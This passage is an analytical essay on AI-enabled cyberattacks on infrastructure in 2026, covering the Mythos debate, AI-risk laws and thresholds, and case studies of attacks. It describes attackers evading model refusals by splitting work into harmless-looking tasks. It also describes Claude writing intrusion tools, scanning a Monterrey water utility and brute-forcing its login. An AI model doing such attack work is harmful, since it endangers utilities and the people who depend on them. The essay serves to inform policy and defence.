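The argument resumed on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced its model Claude Mythos Preview and declined to release it to the public. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* reports that the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. According to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model*, Anthropic gave access to selected organisations, including Microsoft, Google, Apple and JPMorgan Chase, so that they could repair their software before the flaws became public. Withholding a product costs sales, which suggests real concern, but news that a model is too dangerous to sell is also excellent publicity.

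Two days later LeCun wrote, "Mythos drama = BS from self-delusion", according to NewsX. This accusation differed from the one he had made in November, because people who have deluded themselves believe their own warnings and aren't deliberately misleading anyone.

LeCun was replying to Aisle, a security company that said smaller, cheaper models could replicate much of the analysis Anthropic had showcased, according to Telecomlive's *Meta’s most-popular former employee and father of AI Yann LeCun*. If Aisle is right, Anthropic's Mythos model is less special, but the danger is no smaller because attackers can use the cheaper models too. Keeping Mythos from attackers would also achieve less.

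Gary Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, also suspected that Anthropic had exaggerated, though he noted that he couldn't test the model himself. He repeated a friend's observation that outsiders can't tell real concern from fear used as marketing. LeCun had warned a senator not to let such fears lead him into regulation, but Marcus concluded that governments should oversee what companies release, because otherwise the public has to trust individual chief executives. Rob Wiblin, in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, was "50/50" on the question, although his explainer video had helped to spread the alarm.

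*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a June review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, distinguishes finding a flaw in software from building an exploit, which means working out how to use a known flaw to make the software do something it shouldn't. People had been confusing the two abilities.

Mythos Preview was clearly better than earlier models at building exploits. Epoch combined about 15 standard tests into one index and put the model roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of three to 13 months. Sceptics had pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about as well on several tests. Epoch explained that some comparisons used an earlier, weaker version of Mythos, and others used tests on which both models were close to the maximum score. Four sets of tests accounted for much of the jump. Anthropic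 designed one of them, but Britain's AI Security Institute designed another. The institute's own paper, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, also reported a "step up".

The evidence on how well Anthropic's Mythos model finds software flaws was mixed. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142 per cent in April and 262 per cent in May. But Anthropic was providing its partners with up to $100 million in credits to use Mythos, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on that budget. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, thought Mythos was as good as elite human researchers. Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a code library that its maintainers had already checked with several AI tools. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos did better than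 those tools.

Epoch concluded that the model's abilities were not just hype. LeCun's dismissal therefore looks wrong about exploits, but Aisle's doubts about the search for flaws remain reasonable. Most of this evidence concerns ordinary software, and an attacker who can break into a browser still has to learn how to make a water plant operate dangerously.

### Interest and truth

A claim can serve the company that makes it and still be true. Anthropic had an interest in making Mythos look powerful, and Mythos was in fact powerful at building exploits. An earlier claim held up less well. In 2024 Jason Clinton, then Anthropic's security chief, said that the company's Opus model could identify complex flaws in source code. The Stack reported that he backed down after the researcher Sean Heelan pointed out that the model appeared to have invented both a flaw and its repair. Anthropic had much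 the same interest in both cases, so people had to check the claims themselves to learn which would hold up.

A company's interest in a warning shows where to look for errors in it. The company decides which incidents to publish, which details to leave out and how to describe the rest, and even an honest company may make those choices in its own favour. Before writing a law, legislators therefore have good reason to ask for evidence that the company doesn't control, such as indicators that other defenders can search for, confirmation from victims, or tests by outsiders. Outsiders have tested Mythos, but they can't examine Anthropic's records of the espionage campaign. The announcement a year later by CISA, which doesn't sell AI models, makes the general pattern more believable.

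The critics have commercial interests too. When LeCun replied to Murphy, he worked for Meta, which had released its Llama models openly. He has since founded AMI Labs, an open-source company that raised €1 billion to develop an alternative to language models, according to TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026). Sacks is a venture capitalist, and investors in start-ups could lose money if regulation favoured large companies. Aisle may win customers if people believe they don't need Anthropic's best model. Capacity's *‘Don’t listen to CEOs’* (2026) reports that in May 2026 LeCun advised people not to listen to chief executives because they have "a vested interest" in the power of their products, but the same caution applies to him when he calls language models overrated, since his company is developing a competing technology.

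Even so, LeCun's positions don't always match his interests. In June 2026 the US government temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models, a move that might have helped European developers such as his company. He condemned the restriction and compared it to banning the printing press.

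## The case that large harm short of extinction is reason enough to act

A government can act on a danger that could kill hundreds of people without first settling whether AI could cause human extinction or what Anthropic's motives are. Most countries regulate airliners and dams, though neither threatens the survival of the human species. Some people want governments to treat AI the same way, with rules that match the harm it could plausibly do.

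### The argument and who makes it

The argument has three premises:

1. Societies already regulate activities that could kill many people or cost billions, such as flying, damming rivers and making chemicals, although none of these threatens humanity's survival.
2. AI could raise the chance of harm on that scale, for instance by helping attackers poison a water supply or black out a region.
3. Some rule on AI would reduce that chance by enough to justify its cost.

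If all three are true, governments have good reason to adopt the rule, whatever the chance of extinction.

The first premise is hard to dispute. An airline can't carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until a regulator has certified the design. American regulators put a dam in their highest hazard class if its failure would probably kill even one person. European governments agreed on common rules for dangerous chemical plants in 1982, after an accident at Seveso in Italy spread dioxin over nearby towns but killed no one at the time.

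But aviation and dam regulators supervise the aircraft and dams that might fail. An AI model that writes an attacker's code is further from the harm, because the attacker and the utility stand in between, and a government might save more lives by regulating the utility. The first premise is a reason to regulate somebody, but the argument also needs the third premise, which is easy to overlook, to show that this should be an AI developer.

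Yoshua Bengio made a version of the argument to a Canadian parliamentary committee. According to openparliament.ca, he described possible futures that ran from wonderful to terrible, with "human extinction and many things in between", and said public policy should "avoid the catastrophic cases". He didn't mention water or power. He was also worried about AI that might turn against people, a concern that is compatible with the argument from severe harm.

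Bengio is also the first author of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which covers cyberattacks as well as loss of control. It presents evidence for governments and leaves the choice of policy to them, so it supports the second premise more than the conclusion. An earlier edition discussed whether to act early or wait for better evidence. Staff at the California State Assembly quoted that passage when they analysed a draft of SB 53, the state's law on the largest AI developers. They also noted that a model could disrupt critical infrastructure.

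California's legislators then also adopted this conclusion in *SB 53* (2025). In the bill's opening findings, they express concern about "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking, biological attacks, and loss of control". They don't rank these dangers or make action on hacking depend on concern about loss of control.

### When a rule is worth its cost

A simple calculation shows what the third premise requires. All of its inputs are invented. Suppose that in any given year there is a 2 per cent chance of an AI-enabled attack that does $50 billion of damage. The average loss is 0.02 × $50 billion, or $1 billion a year. A rule is worth having if

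yearly chance × damage × share of the risk removed > yearly cost of the rule.

If the rule removed a fifth of the risk, it would save an average of $200 million a year. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* puts the number of companies that fall under SB 53 at about five to eight. If eight companies each spent $5 million a year on testing and paperwork, the rule would cost $40 million a year. The savings would be five times the cost, and the rule would break even if it removed only 4 per cent of the risk.

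Changing one input at a time can reverse the answer:

| Yearly chance | Damage | Share of risk removed | Average yearly saving | Yearly cost | Worth it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $50 billion | 20% | $200 million | $40 million | Yes |
| 0.2% | $50 billion | 20% | $20 million | $40 million | No |
| 2% | $5 billion | 20% | $20 million | $40 million | No |
| 2% | $50 billion | 2% | $20 million | $40 million | No |
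| 2% | $50 billion | 20% | $200 million | $500 million | No |

The higher cost in the last row is plausible, because safety measures can cost much more than paperwork. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring had a computing overhead of about 20 per cent. A rule might also delay products that utilities could use to defend themselves.

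The calculation leaves out deaths. American agencies have commonly valued preventing one death at $10 million or more, so an attack that killed 1,000 people would add at least $10 billion to the damage. The average of $1 billion a year also represents a loss of $50 billion in one year out of fifty and no loss in the others. A government might reasonably pay more than $1 billion a year to avoid that, much as homeowners pay more for fire insurance than they expect to claim.

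Companies can estimate the cost of a rule reasonably well, and past blackouts and storms give some idea of the damage an attack would cause. The yearly chance of such an attack is much harder to estimate. If it were 2 per cent, there would be an 82 per cent chance of ten years without one. If it were 0.2 per cent, that chance would be 98 per cent. Ten years without an attack would therefore be weak evidence about which figure is right, even though the rule is worth its cost only at the higher one.

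The share of the risk that a rule removes is probably the least known input. Nobody can count the attacks a rule prevented. Some attackers would succeed without AI, and a rule on AI wouldn't stop them. Others could switch to an open-weight model if a developer banned them. A law that mainly requires companies to publish their plans doesn't stop attackers directly, so it might remove only a small part of the risk, but it also costs little.

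### Where laws and companies draw the line

The calculation applies to harm of any size, but legislators have to decide which harms a law will cover. California's first attempt at such a law, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm", which included mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The bill gave no number for mass casualties. It covered models that carried out an attack or gave "precise instructions" for one, and the damage from a series of attacks could be added together. Developers would also have had to consider whether shutting down a model would itself disrupt infrastructure.

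The governor vetoed that bill and in September 2025 signed SB 53, which Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes as less strict. The law has been in force since 1 January 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime with "no meaningful human oversight".

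The definition doesn't name infrastructure, and its condition about oversight matters more than its numerical thresholds. Suppose attackers use a model to break into a water company, approve each important step themselves and poison 60 people. That is enough victims, but the clause on cyberattacks probably wouldn't apply because people were overseeing the model. SB 1047 could have covered the same attack if the model had given precise instructions and the deaths had counted as mass casualties. People have been in charge of most known attacks with AI, so SB 1047, which failed, fits those attacks better than the law that passed.

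New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now uses the same definition. Its final amendment is dated 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. In both states they have 24 hours to tell the authorities if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

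The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with EU law, covers "systemic" risks, including large cyberattacks on critical systems, but sets no threshold for deaths or financial damage. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet both the code and California's law. The framework repeats the law's $1 billion figure but refers to more than 50 deaths, while the law also counts serious injuries.

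OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a much higher bar, defining "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The policy has two danger levels for hacking ability, High and Critical. A model reaches Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. The policy gives the hacking of "military or industrial systems" as one possible result. In *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026), OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level. OpenAI had begun rewriting the policy by August, so its thresholds may change.

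Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets no numerical threshold for "catastrophic risk", using the term for the most severe harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". The company deals with California's thresholds in a separate compliance framework. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the policy advocate Nathan Calvin criticised that framework as weaker, with no binding provisions on how Anthropic uses its models internally.

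| Law or policy | People harmed | Money | Infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | "Mass casualties", no number | $500 million or more | Named in the definition |
| SB 53 | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | Not named in the definition |
| RAISE Act, as amended | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | Not named in the definition |
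| EU code of practice | No number | No number | Attacks on critical systems |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Industrial systems, at the Critical level |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | No number | No number | "Global systems" |

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in Congress, sets an even lower threshold of ten deaths or $100 million in damage. The threshold in OpenAI's policy is more than a hundred times higher for deaths and more than a thousand times higher for damage. The hypothetical $50 billion attack would far exceed the states' threshold for damage but fall well short of OpenAI's. People who agree that AI poses a "catastrophic" risk may therefore be thinking of very different events.

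### Could small failures add up to a collapse?

Attacks too small to reach any of these thresholds might still matter to people who care only about existential risk, if enough such attacks could bring a society down. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh allows for this in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), which distinguishes decisive from accumulative risks. A decisive risk is the risk of a sudden, overwhelming event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence. Kasirzadeh attributes this conventional picture to writers such as Toby Ord, who treats a catastrophe as "a single decisive event". An accumulative risk comes from smaller harms, usually classed as ethical or social problems, that build up past a critical threshold. The result could be existential without being extinction, since a permanent collapse would also destroy humanity's potential.

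The argument is that each attack on infrastructure uses up money and spare parts and tires repair crews, so that eventually a storm or a war arrives when the system has no reserves left.

Whether this happens depends on how fast people can make repairs. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a country can restore 60 plants a year. If attackers disable 40 a year, the crews keep up. If attackers disable 80, the backlog grows by 20 a year, and after five years 100 plants are out of service. AI could move a country from the first situation to the second by letting attackers hit many more plants. Repairs would slow if many plants needed the same scarce part.

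But as the backlog grew, the country would have five years to train more crews, stock more parts and take controllers off the internet. Ukraine has kept repairing its power grid through years of Russian missile strikes, which destroy equipment that a cyberattack often leaves intact. Ukrainians have endured long blackouts, but their state hasn't collapsed. Repeated cyberattacks on utilities seem unlikely to cause a permanent collapse by themselves. Kasirzadeh's hypothesis, though, concerns many kinds of harm building up together, and a country whose people had also lost trust in their government might respond much less well.

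A legal threshold of more than 50 deaths in a single incident leaves a gap. Ten separate attacks that each killed 20 people would kill 200, but none would reach the threshold. SB 1047, which referred to a "series of cyberattacks", could have counted the ten together. OpenAI's policy would also exclude much gradual damage, because it closely tracks only dangers whose harm is "instantaneous or irremediable". A government can close the gap in the law without deciding whether the attacks are an existential risk, because 200 deaths are a severe harm.

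### Inflated claims and elastic definitions

Any threshold gives people who want a particular danger regulated a reason to exaggerate it. If a law covers harm to more than 50 people, they have an incentive to claim that the danger could harm that many. The claim is hard to refute in advance because such laws cover risks as well as past events.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act partly address this objection. Both forbid developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, whether they exaggerate the danger or hide it. Large developers must also disclose how far outsiders took part in their risk assessments. But both laws exempt statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time, which would protect most honest forecasts that turn out wrong. In New York the penalty is at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones,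 which is small for companies with revenue above $500 million. The ban also doesn't cover campaigners, politicians or security firms, who can exaggerate too.

A second objection is that "catastrophic" can be defined to cover almost anything. SB 1047 was open to this criticism because its list of critical harms ended with "other grave harms" of comparable severity. The numerical thresholds have also changed. A draft of SB 53 set the threshold at more than 100 people, according to the Assembly's analysis, and the final law halved it. New York's threshold fell similarly, from 100 or more deaths or serious injuries before the amendment, according to TechRepublic's *RAISE Act*.

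The final laws are tighter in other respects. They have no catch-all clause, and they exclude harm from information that is publicly available elsewhere in a similar form, so a model has to add something to what is already public. California's technology department must review every year which models and developers the law covers, but that review doesn't extend to the definition of catastrophic risk, which would take another vote of the legislature to change. For attacks on infrastructure, that definition already looks too narrow, since it can miss a deadly attack that people directed.

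The dollar threshold is easier to apply broadly. Neither state counts a fall in a company's share price as damage, but both include intangible property in their definitions of property. If an AI agent acting alone destroyed data worth $1 million at each of 2,000 companies in one incident, the loss could qualify as catastrophic even if nobody was hurt and the water supply was unaffected.

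## The case that the real problem is old, weak security

Many industrial-security specialists would start with utilities rather than with the companies that build AI models, which California's SB 53 regulates. In their view, attackers get in through default passwords, controllers left on the internet and unpatched equipment, and AI only helps them do it faster. A utility that fixed these weaknesses would be safer from attackers whether or not they use AI.

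### Familiar weaknesses, faster attacks

The most detailed evidence for this view comes from Dragos' *AI in the Breach* (2026). Dragos, which sells industrial security, helped investigate an intrusion at a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, where an attacker's AI model found a possible route to the control systems but couldn't get in. Dragos says that it has not seen attackers use autonomous AI to break into and disrupt infrastructure, and that current models give attackers no new abilities specific to control systems.

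AI did reduce the time and knowledge an attack required. According to Dragos, it cut tool-building from days or weeks to hours, and it identified industrial equipment for an attacker who showed no real understanding of it. An intruder who would once have stolen some files and left may now notice an adjacent control system.

Dragos sells protection and gains from alarm, so its statement that autonomous attacks haven't appeared is more believable than a warning from it would be. The same interest is a reason to be more skeptical when it says that passwords and firewalls are no longer enough and that utilities need to monitor their control networks, a service it sells. Dragos can also only report what it sees, and the plants with the worst security are probably the least likely to notice an intruder or to hire anyone to look for one.

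Other specialists agree about the weaknesses. In Axios' *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (August 2026), Diana Kelley of Noma Security says that AI lowers the "time, cost, and expertise" needed to exploit existing weaknesses. Markus Mueller of Nozomi Networks says that attackers might once have had to obtain a controller or study its manuals before attacking it. Both work for companies that sell security, but CISA, a government agency, reached much the same judgement in November.

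The weaknesses are older than today's AI. Senator Angus King told Congress about five years ago that the security of American water utilities was "an extremely dangerous situation". During the Biden administration, the Environmental Protection Agency tried to make utilities adopt basic security measures, then withdrew the requirement after states and industry groups challenged it in court.

### The subversive trilemma

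If weak security were the only factor, attackers would probably have done far more damage by now. Lennart Maschmeyer, who studies security at ETH Zürich, offers an explanation for why they haven't in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021). He compares hacking to the work of spies and saboteurs. The attacker secretly exploits a system that somebody else designed and turns it against its owner. An owner who notices can remove the malicious software and repair the flaw, so an attack usually fails once it is discovered.

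Staying hidden and learning how an unfamiliar system works both take effort, which limits an operation in three ways:

- Speed is the time from the start of the operation until it has an effect.
- Intensity is how severely the operation affects each target and how many targets it reaches.
- Control is how far the attacker controls the hacked system and what happens as a result.

An attacker who improves speed, intensity or control tends to lose on the other two. A hurried attacker has less time to study the target and makes more mistakes. Attacking many targets gives more people a chance to notice. Precise control takes long preparation, and avoiding unintended damage means keeping the attack narrow. Maschmeyer concludes that an attacker can maximise at most two of the three.

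Malware can spread in ways its creators did not intend. Stuxnet, the computer virus that sabotaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, spread far beyond the plant, apparently by accident, and a Belarusian antivirus company discovered it in 2010. The Morris worm, released in 1988, was meant to map the early internet harmlessly, but it spread so aggressively that it disrupted much of the network.

Maschmeyer tested the theory on Russia's conflict with Ukraine, which included five major disruptive cyber operations. In *The Myth of Cyberwar and the Realities of Subversion*, published by the Modern War Institute, he says the five suggest that such operations will have modest strategic value. Jason Healey objected in Lawfare in 2022 that this assessment ignored several key factors. Maschmeyer replied, also in Lawfare, that cyber operations become less effective as an attacker's goals become more important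 and urgent.

That debate is about whether hacking helps a state achieve its political goals, not whether it hurts people. Poisoning a town's water could kill people even if it gained the attacking government nothing. The trilemma also matters less to an attacker who doesn't need to stay hidden. For example, someone who only wants to stop a pump for an afternoon can find its controller on the internet, stop the pump and leave.

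### Which limits AI might loosen

AI most clearly improves speed. Maschmeyer noted in 2021 that studying a target and writing the code to exploit it could take months, and Dragos saw AI shorten both tasks. Human decisions may then become the main delay. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) argues that people will probably want, or have, to stay involved in strategic decisions however capable AI becomes. An article in War on the Rocks blames the slowness of US Cyber Command, the military's hacking force, on its organisational design rather than its technology. AI might therefore speed up a small criminal gang more than an army with many layers of approval.

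AI could also increase an attack's intensity by letting one crew target many plants at once. More victims would make discovery more likely, and the first to notice could warn the rest. But a warning helps only utilities that can act on it quickly, and many are slow to install security updates. The damage to each plant depends more on its physical safeguards, which AI doesn't remove.

Control looks like the hardest of the three to improve. The AI agents that Zhou and colleagues tested maintained a harmful condition in less than a third of their runs. That rate is worrying, but an attacker who needed a particular result could not have relied on it. An attacker can also lose control of an unsupervised agent, just as the Morris worm's creator lost control of the worm.

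Maschmeyer's trade-offs hold when everything else stays equal, but a better tool lets an attacker do more. Suppose AI cut the preparation for an attack from six months to one. The attacker could strike five months sooner, prepare attacks on six plants in the original time, or spend the extra months rehearsing one attack. The attacker would still have to choose, but every option would be more dangerous than before.

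In *The AI Revolution in Cyber Conflict*, Maschmeyer (2026) expects AI to favour defenders because it "excels at detection but struggles with deception". That advantage is plausible for a bank with a security team, but it would do little for a small water company that has nobody watching its network.

### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, also want to strengthen the systems that attackers target, but they start from a general theory of technology. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society while people stayed in control of them. They expect AI's largest effects to take decades, because organisations change slowly. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, until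 their owners redesigned them around production lines. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they add that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that developers can prevent misuse by training models to refuse harmful requests, because whether a task is harmful often depends on context the model lacks. A request for a persuasive email, for example, may not show whether the email is for marketing or fraud. The attackers in Anthropic's 2025 espionage report took advantage of this by splitting their work into tasks that each looked harmless. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore rely mainly on defences at the targets of attacks, such as email filters and more secure infrastructure. They think the same defences would also help against an AI that pursued its own goals.

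They call this approach resilience, which means improving society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. They reject nonproliferation, which means limiting who can obtain powerful AI, for instance by banning open-weight models. They argue that the knowledge needed to build such models is already widespread and that training costs keep falling. If everyone depended on a few companies' models, a flaw in one could affect many users at once. They also warn that "reframing existing risks as AI risks" would be counterproductive if it led governments to favour measures aimed only at AI.

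Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call resilience "the most neglected component today" of the defences against AI risks. Their essay announces a non-profit that will study resilience, among other subjects, so they have some interest in calling it neglected. The failed attempt to set security rules for American water utilities suggests they are right, at least about water.

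But if organisations adopt technology slowly, as the theory holds, a water company will be slow to use AI for defence, while a criminal can start using it right away. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this point about attackers in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), writing that under-defended systems, including hospitals, power grids and small government agencies, "will be at real risk".

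They still think defenders can come out ahead, and they cite fuzzers, programs that find flaws by feeding software huge numbers of unusual inputs. Fuzzers have been free for years and far outperform unaided people, yet they became core defensive tools. This is a good precedent for software companies, which can test and repair their own code, but a weaker one for a water company that runs somebody else's software on a 15-year-old controller. Attackers can also find default passwords without a fuzzer.

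### More attacks of the same kind

Even if AI adds no new technique, it can increase total harm by increasing the number of attacks. The United States alone has about 50,000 community water systems, most of them small, and there have never been enough skilled attackers to try more than a few. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, Sulmeyer (2026) writes that cyberattacks have rarely had broad, lasting effects because attackers struggle to assemble enough experts, predict the results and work within complicated secrecy rules. Of these difficulties, AI most directly eases the shortage of experts.

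The total harm in a year is roughly

number of attempts × share that succeed × average harm from a success.

If 20 crews knew how to attack control systems, each tried 10 plants a year, and one attempt in ten succeeded, there would be 20 successful attacks a year. If AI raised the number of crews to 100 and let each try 20 plants, there would be 2,000 attempts and 200 successes. Even if the newcomers were less skilled and the overall success rate fell to one in twenty, there would be 100 successes, five times as many as before. Every attack might look familiar to Dragos's investigators, but the country would need far more people to respond.

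This reply assumes that most of the weak plants were spared because attackers lacked skill. The Monterrey intrusion partly supports that, since the attacker relied on AI for knowledge of control systems. But many plants may have been safe because nobody had much to gain by attacking them. Criminals usually want money, and governments may fear retaliation. AI would change little for those plants. More attacks also doesn't mean worse ones. According to Axios, the attacks on American water systems in the summer of 2026 altered water pressure in some towns and led to precautionary boil-water notices. Ten times as many attacks would be a serious national problem but would not necessarily cause mass casualties.

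Security specialists can answer with the same formula. If utilities cut the success rate from one in ten to one in a hundred, 2,000 attempts would again produce only 20 successes. RAND's *Hardening Critical Infrastructure Software in an Era of Rapid AI Advancement* (2026) attributes the "acute risk" to the combination of ageing software, fast-improving AI and growing dependence on connected systems. Because old weaknesses and low-cost attacks multiply each other's effects, which one a government can reduce sooner and at lower cost matters more than which is the "real" problem. A utility may wait a decade to replace a controller, but it can usually disconnect one from the internet much sooner.

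### Where the four views part

People who worry most about extinction, critics who suspect regulatory capture, supporters of rules against severe harm and specialists who blame weak security disagree on five main questions:

1. What have attackers actually done with AI? The security specialists' case would weaken if AI had already enabled damage that attackers couldn't otherwise have caused. If it hasn't, supporters of rules against severe harm are relying more on forecasts.
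2. What can AI models do? A laboratory test may reveal an ability before any attacker uses it, but people disagree about how closely the test resembles a working plant with alarms and staff.
3. How bad can the harm get? An attack that kills hundreds would justify costlier rules than one that leads to a week of boil-water notices. To someone focused on extinction, both are lesser dangers.
4. Who gains from the warnings? The answer depends on which rules have followed the warnings and which companies those rules have hurt.
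5. What should governments regulate? They could halt the development of more capable AI, as MIRI wants, or require developers to manage catastrophic risks, as California does. They could also leave the models alone and make utilities fix their security, or combine rules for both.

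## How attackers have used AI against infrastructure so far

An attacker used AI throughout a break-in at a Mexican water utility in early 2026, and American officials say others are using it to prepare attacks on industrial controllers. Neither case is known to have caused damage. For most of the 2026 attacks that stopped pumps, shut down a generator or spoiled food, there is no public evidence of any connection to AI, and the rest have a much weaker connection than the first two cases.

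The evidence that attackers used AI comes in four strengths:

- Documented: investigators have recovered AI-written code, prompts or similar records from the attack.
- Asserted by officials: a government says attackers used AI but hasn't published how it knows.
- Inferred: people reason from what the attackers managed to do, or from AI tools on servers the attackers probably control.
- Absent: nothing public points to AI, though the attackers may still have used it.

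### The Monterrey water utility

Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker broke into several Mexican government bodies and stole hundreds of millions of citizens' records, as Cybersecurity Dive reported. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) puts the number of government victims at nine, while Dragos' *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications* counts 11, plus a water utility. This case is much better documented than the others because researchers at the security firm Gambit recovered a large amount of material from the attacks in late February.

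The utility provides water and drainage to the Monterrey metropolitan area. Gambit asked Dragos to help with that part of the investigation, and Dragos analysed more than 350 files and other traces of the attack. Most were malicious scripts that AI had written.

The attacker used Anthropic's Claude to plan the intrusion and to write, test and run the tools, and OpenAI's GPT models to analyse the data they collected and organise it into reports in Spanish. The main tool Claude wrote was a 17,000-line program with 49 modules for tasks such as mapping the network and collecting passwords. All of it drew on techniques that were already public. When something failed, Claude revised the program and tried again. A second program, which controlled the hijacked machines, went from a basic version to a professional one in two days.

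The attacker got into the utility's office network in January and told Claude to explore it, without mentioning industrial equipment. Claude found a server running software that passes data between the control systems and the office network and lets staff monitor and control equipment through a web page. It identified the software's purpose and rated the server a valuable target because the control systems probably lay behind it. It also found that a single password protected the login page. Claude then studied the manufacturer's documentation, compiled lists of likely passwords from factory defaults and details about the utility, and tried them automatically. None worked, and Dragos found no sign that the attacker had reached the control systems.

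The attack apparently ended there, so the case provides no evidence about whether Claude could have made the pumps do harm. But it shows that an ordinary defence can stop an AI-assisted attacker, since the utility had presumably chosen a password that was not a factory default or easy to guess.

Claude singled out the control systems without being asked, but a person had chosen the victim and set the task. That person had hacking experience, since Gambit found that they had broken into several of the other victims by hand, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

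Dragos published its findings on 6 May 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI and Anthropic LLMs Used in Critical Infrastructure Cyber-Attack, Warns Dragos*. Claude identified the link to the control systems within hours of getting into the office network. Dragos argues that many more attackers can break into office networks than understand control systems, so AI could direct many intruders towards industrial equipment.

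One case isn't enough to show how often that will happen. A thief who wants citizens' records has little reason to damage a waterworks, even after learning that the control system is nearby. An extortionist would have a reason, because a utility that can't pump water may pay quickly.

### The American advisory on Siemens controllers

The strongest official claim about AI and infrastructure is in an advisory that the NSA and four other US agencies issued on 19 August 2026. They called the danger to Siemens controllers an active threat and "not a theoretical risk".

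The agencies had observed attackers using public scanning services to find Siemens controllers on the internet and getting into them through default or minimal passwords. The attackers had AI write scripts from public information about the controllers, and disguised the scripts as legitimate monitoring software. They used the scripts to read and write data in the controllers' memory. Writing is more serious than reading because a changed value can stop a pump, but the agencies reported no resulting disruption.

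The agencies inferred from the activity that it was "likely" long-term reconnaissance, with the attackers refining their methods and preparing to disrupt the plants later. That inference is reasonable, since the attackers repeatedly tested ways into other people's controllers. But reconnaissance looks much the same whether an attacker plans to strike next month, wants the option in case of war, or never acts.

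The advisory names no attacker or country and describes no destructive effect. It lists equipment damage and safety incidents only as possible consequences of access to a controller. The agencies say AI generated the scripts but don't explain how they know. They may have good reason to keep that secret. Still, outsiders can't check the claim, though they can check parts of the Monterrey case.

The security firm Anomali, in *Iran / Israel Conflict* (2026), soon attributed the AI-written scripts to CyberAv3ngers, a group that US officials link to Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. The attribution is plausible because in July the FBI and CISA had updated a separate advisory, *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), to add Siemens to the makes of controller under attack. But the August advisory doesn't link the scripts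 to the group.

Axios went further and wrote that the device in the August warning had played a key role in that summer's attacks on American water systems. But on 30 July the FBI had said it had seen only two controller models in those attacks, both made by Rockwell Automation (The Hacker News, 2026). Unless investigators later found otherwise, the officials' statement about AI concerns different equipment and is not evidence that the attackers used AI against the water systems.

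CISA's 30 November announcement about software that automates stages of an attack is also an official assertion. CISA responded to those incidents itself, so it presumably has records that could establish some of them as documented cases.

### The French supermarket attack

On 11 and 12 October 2026, attackers changed the defrost settings on refrigeration controllers at more than 700 shops in France. According to IntelFusions' *Iranian OT hackers add AI to their attack workflow* (2026), this caused fires, damaged equipment and ruined food worth tens of millions of euros. Going by published figures, it did the most costly physical damage of any 2026 attack that people have linked to AI.

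On 9 November France blamed Shahid Kaveh, a unit of the Revolutionary Guard's cyber command. The threat-intelligence company Recorded Future, which tracks CyberAv3ngers under another name, thinks the group probably belongs to that unit. The company has not independently tied the group's servers to the French attack.

Much of the argument that AI was involved is based on the group's habits. In October 2024 OpenAI banned accounts that it linked to CyberAv3ngers, whose members had used ChatGPT to look up default passwords for controllers and draft scripts for industrial equipment. Two years later, Recorded Future examined servers that the group probably uses. It found software that connects several AI models to one interface, and chat applications set up for Persian speakers. It also saw traffic between the group's network and servers that host Claude, but the traffic does not show what anyone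 asked, and Recorded Future has not confirmed any specific misuse.

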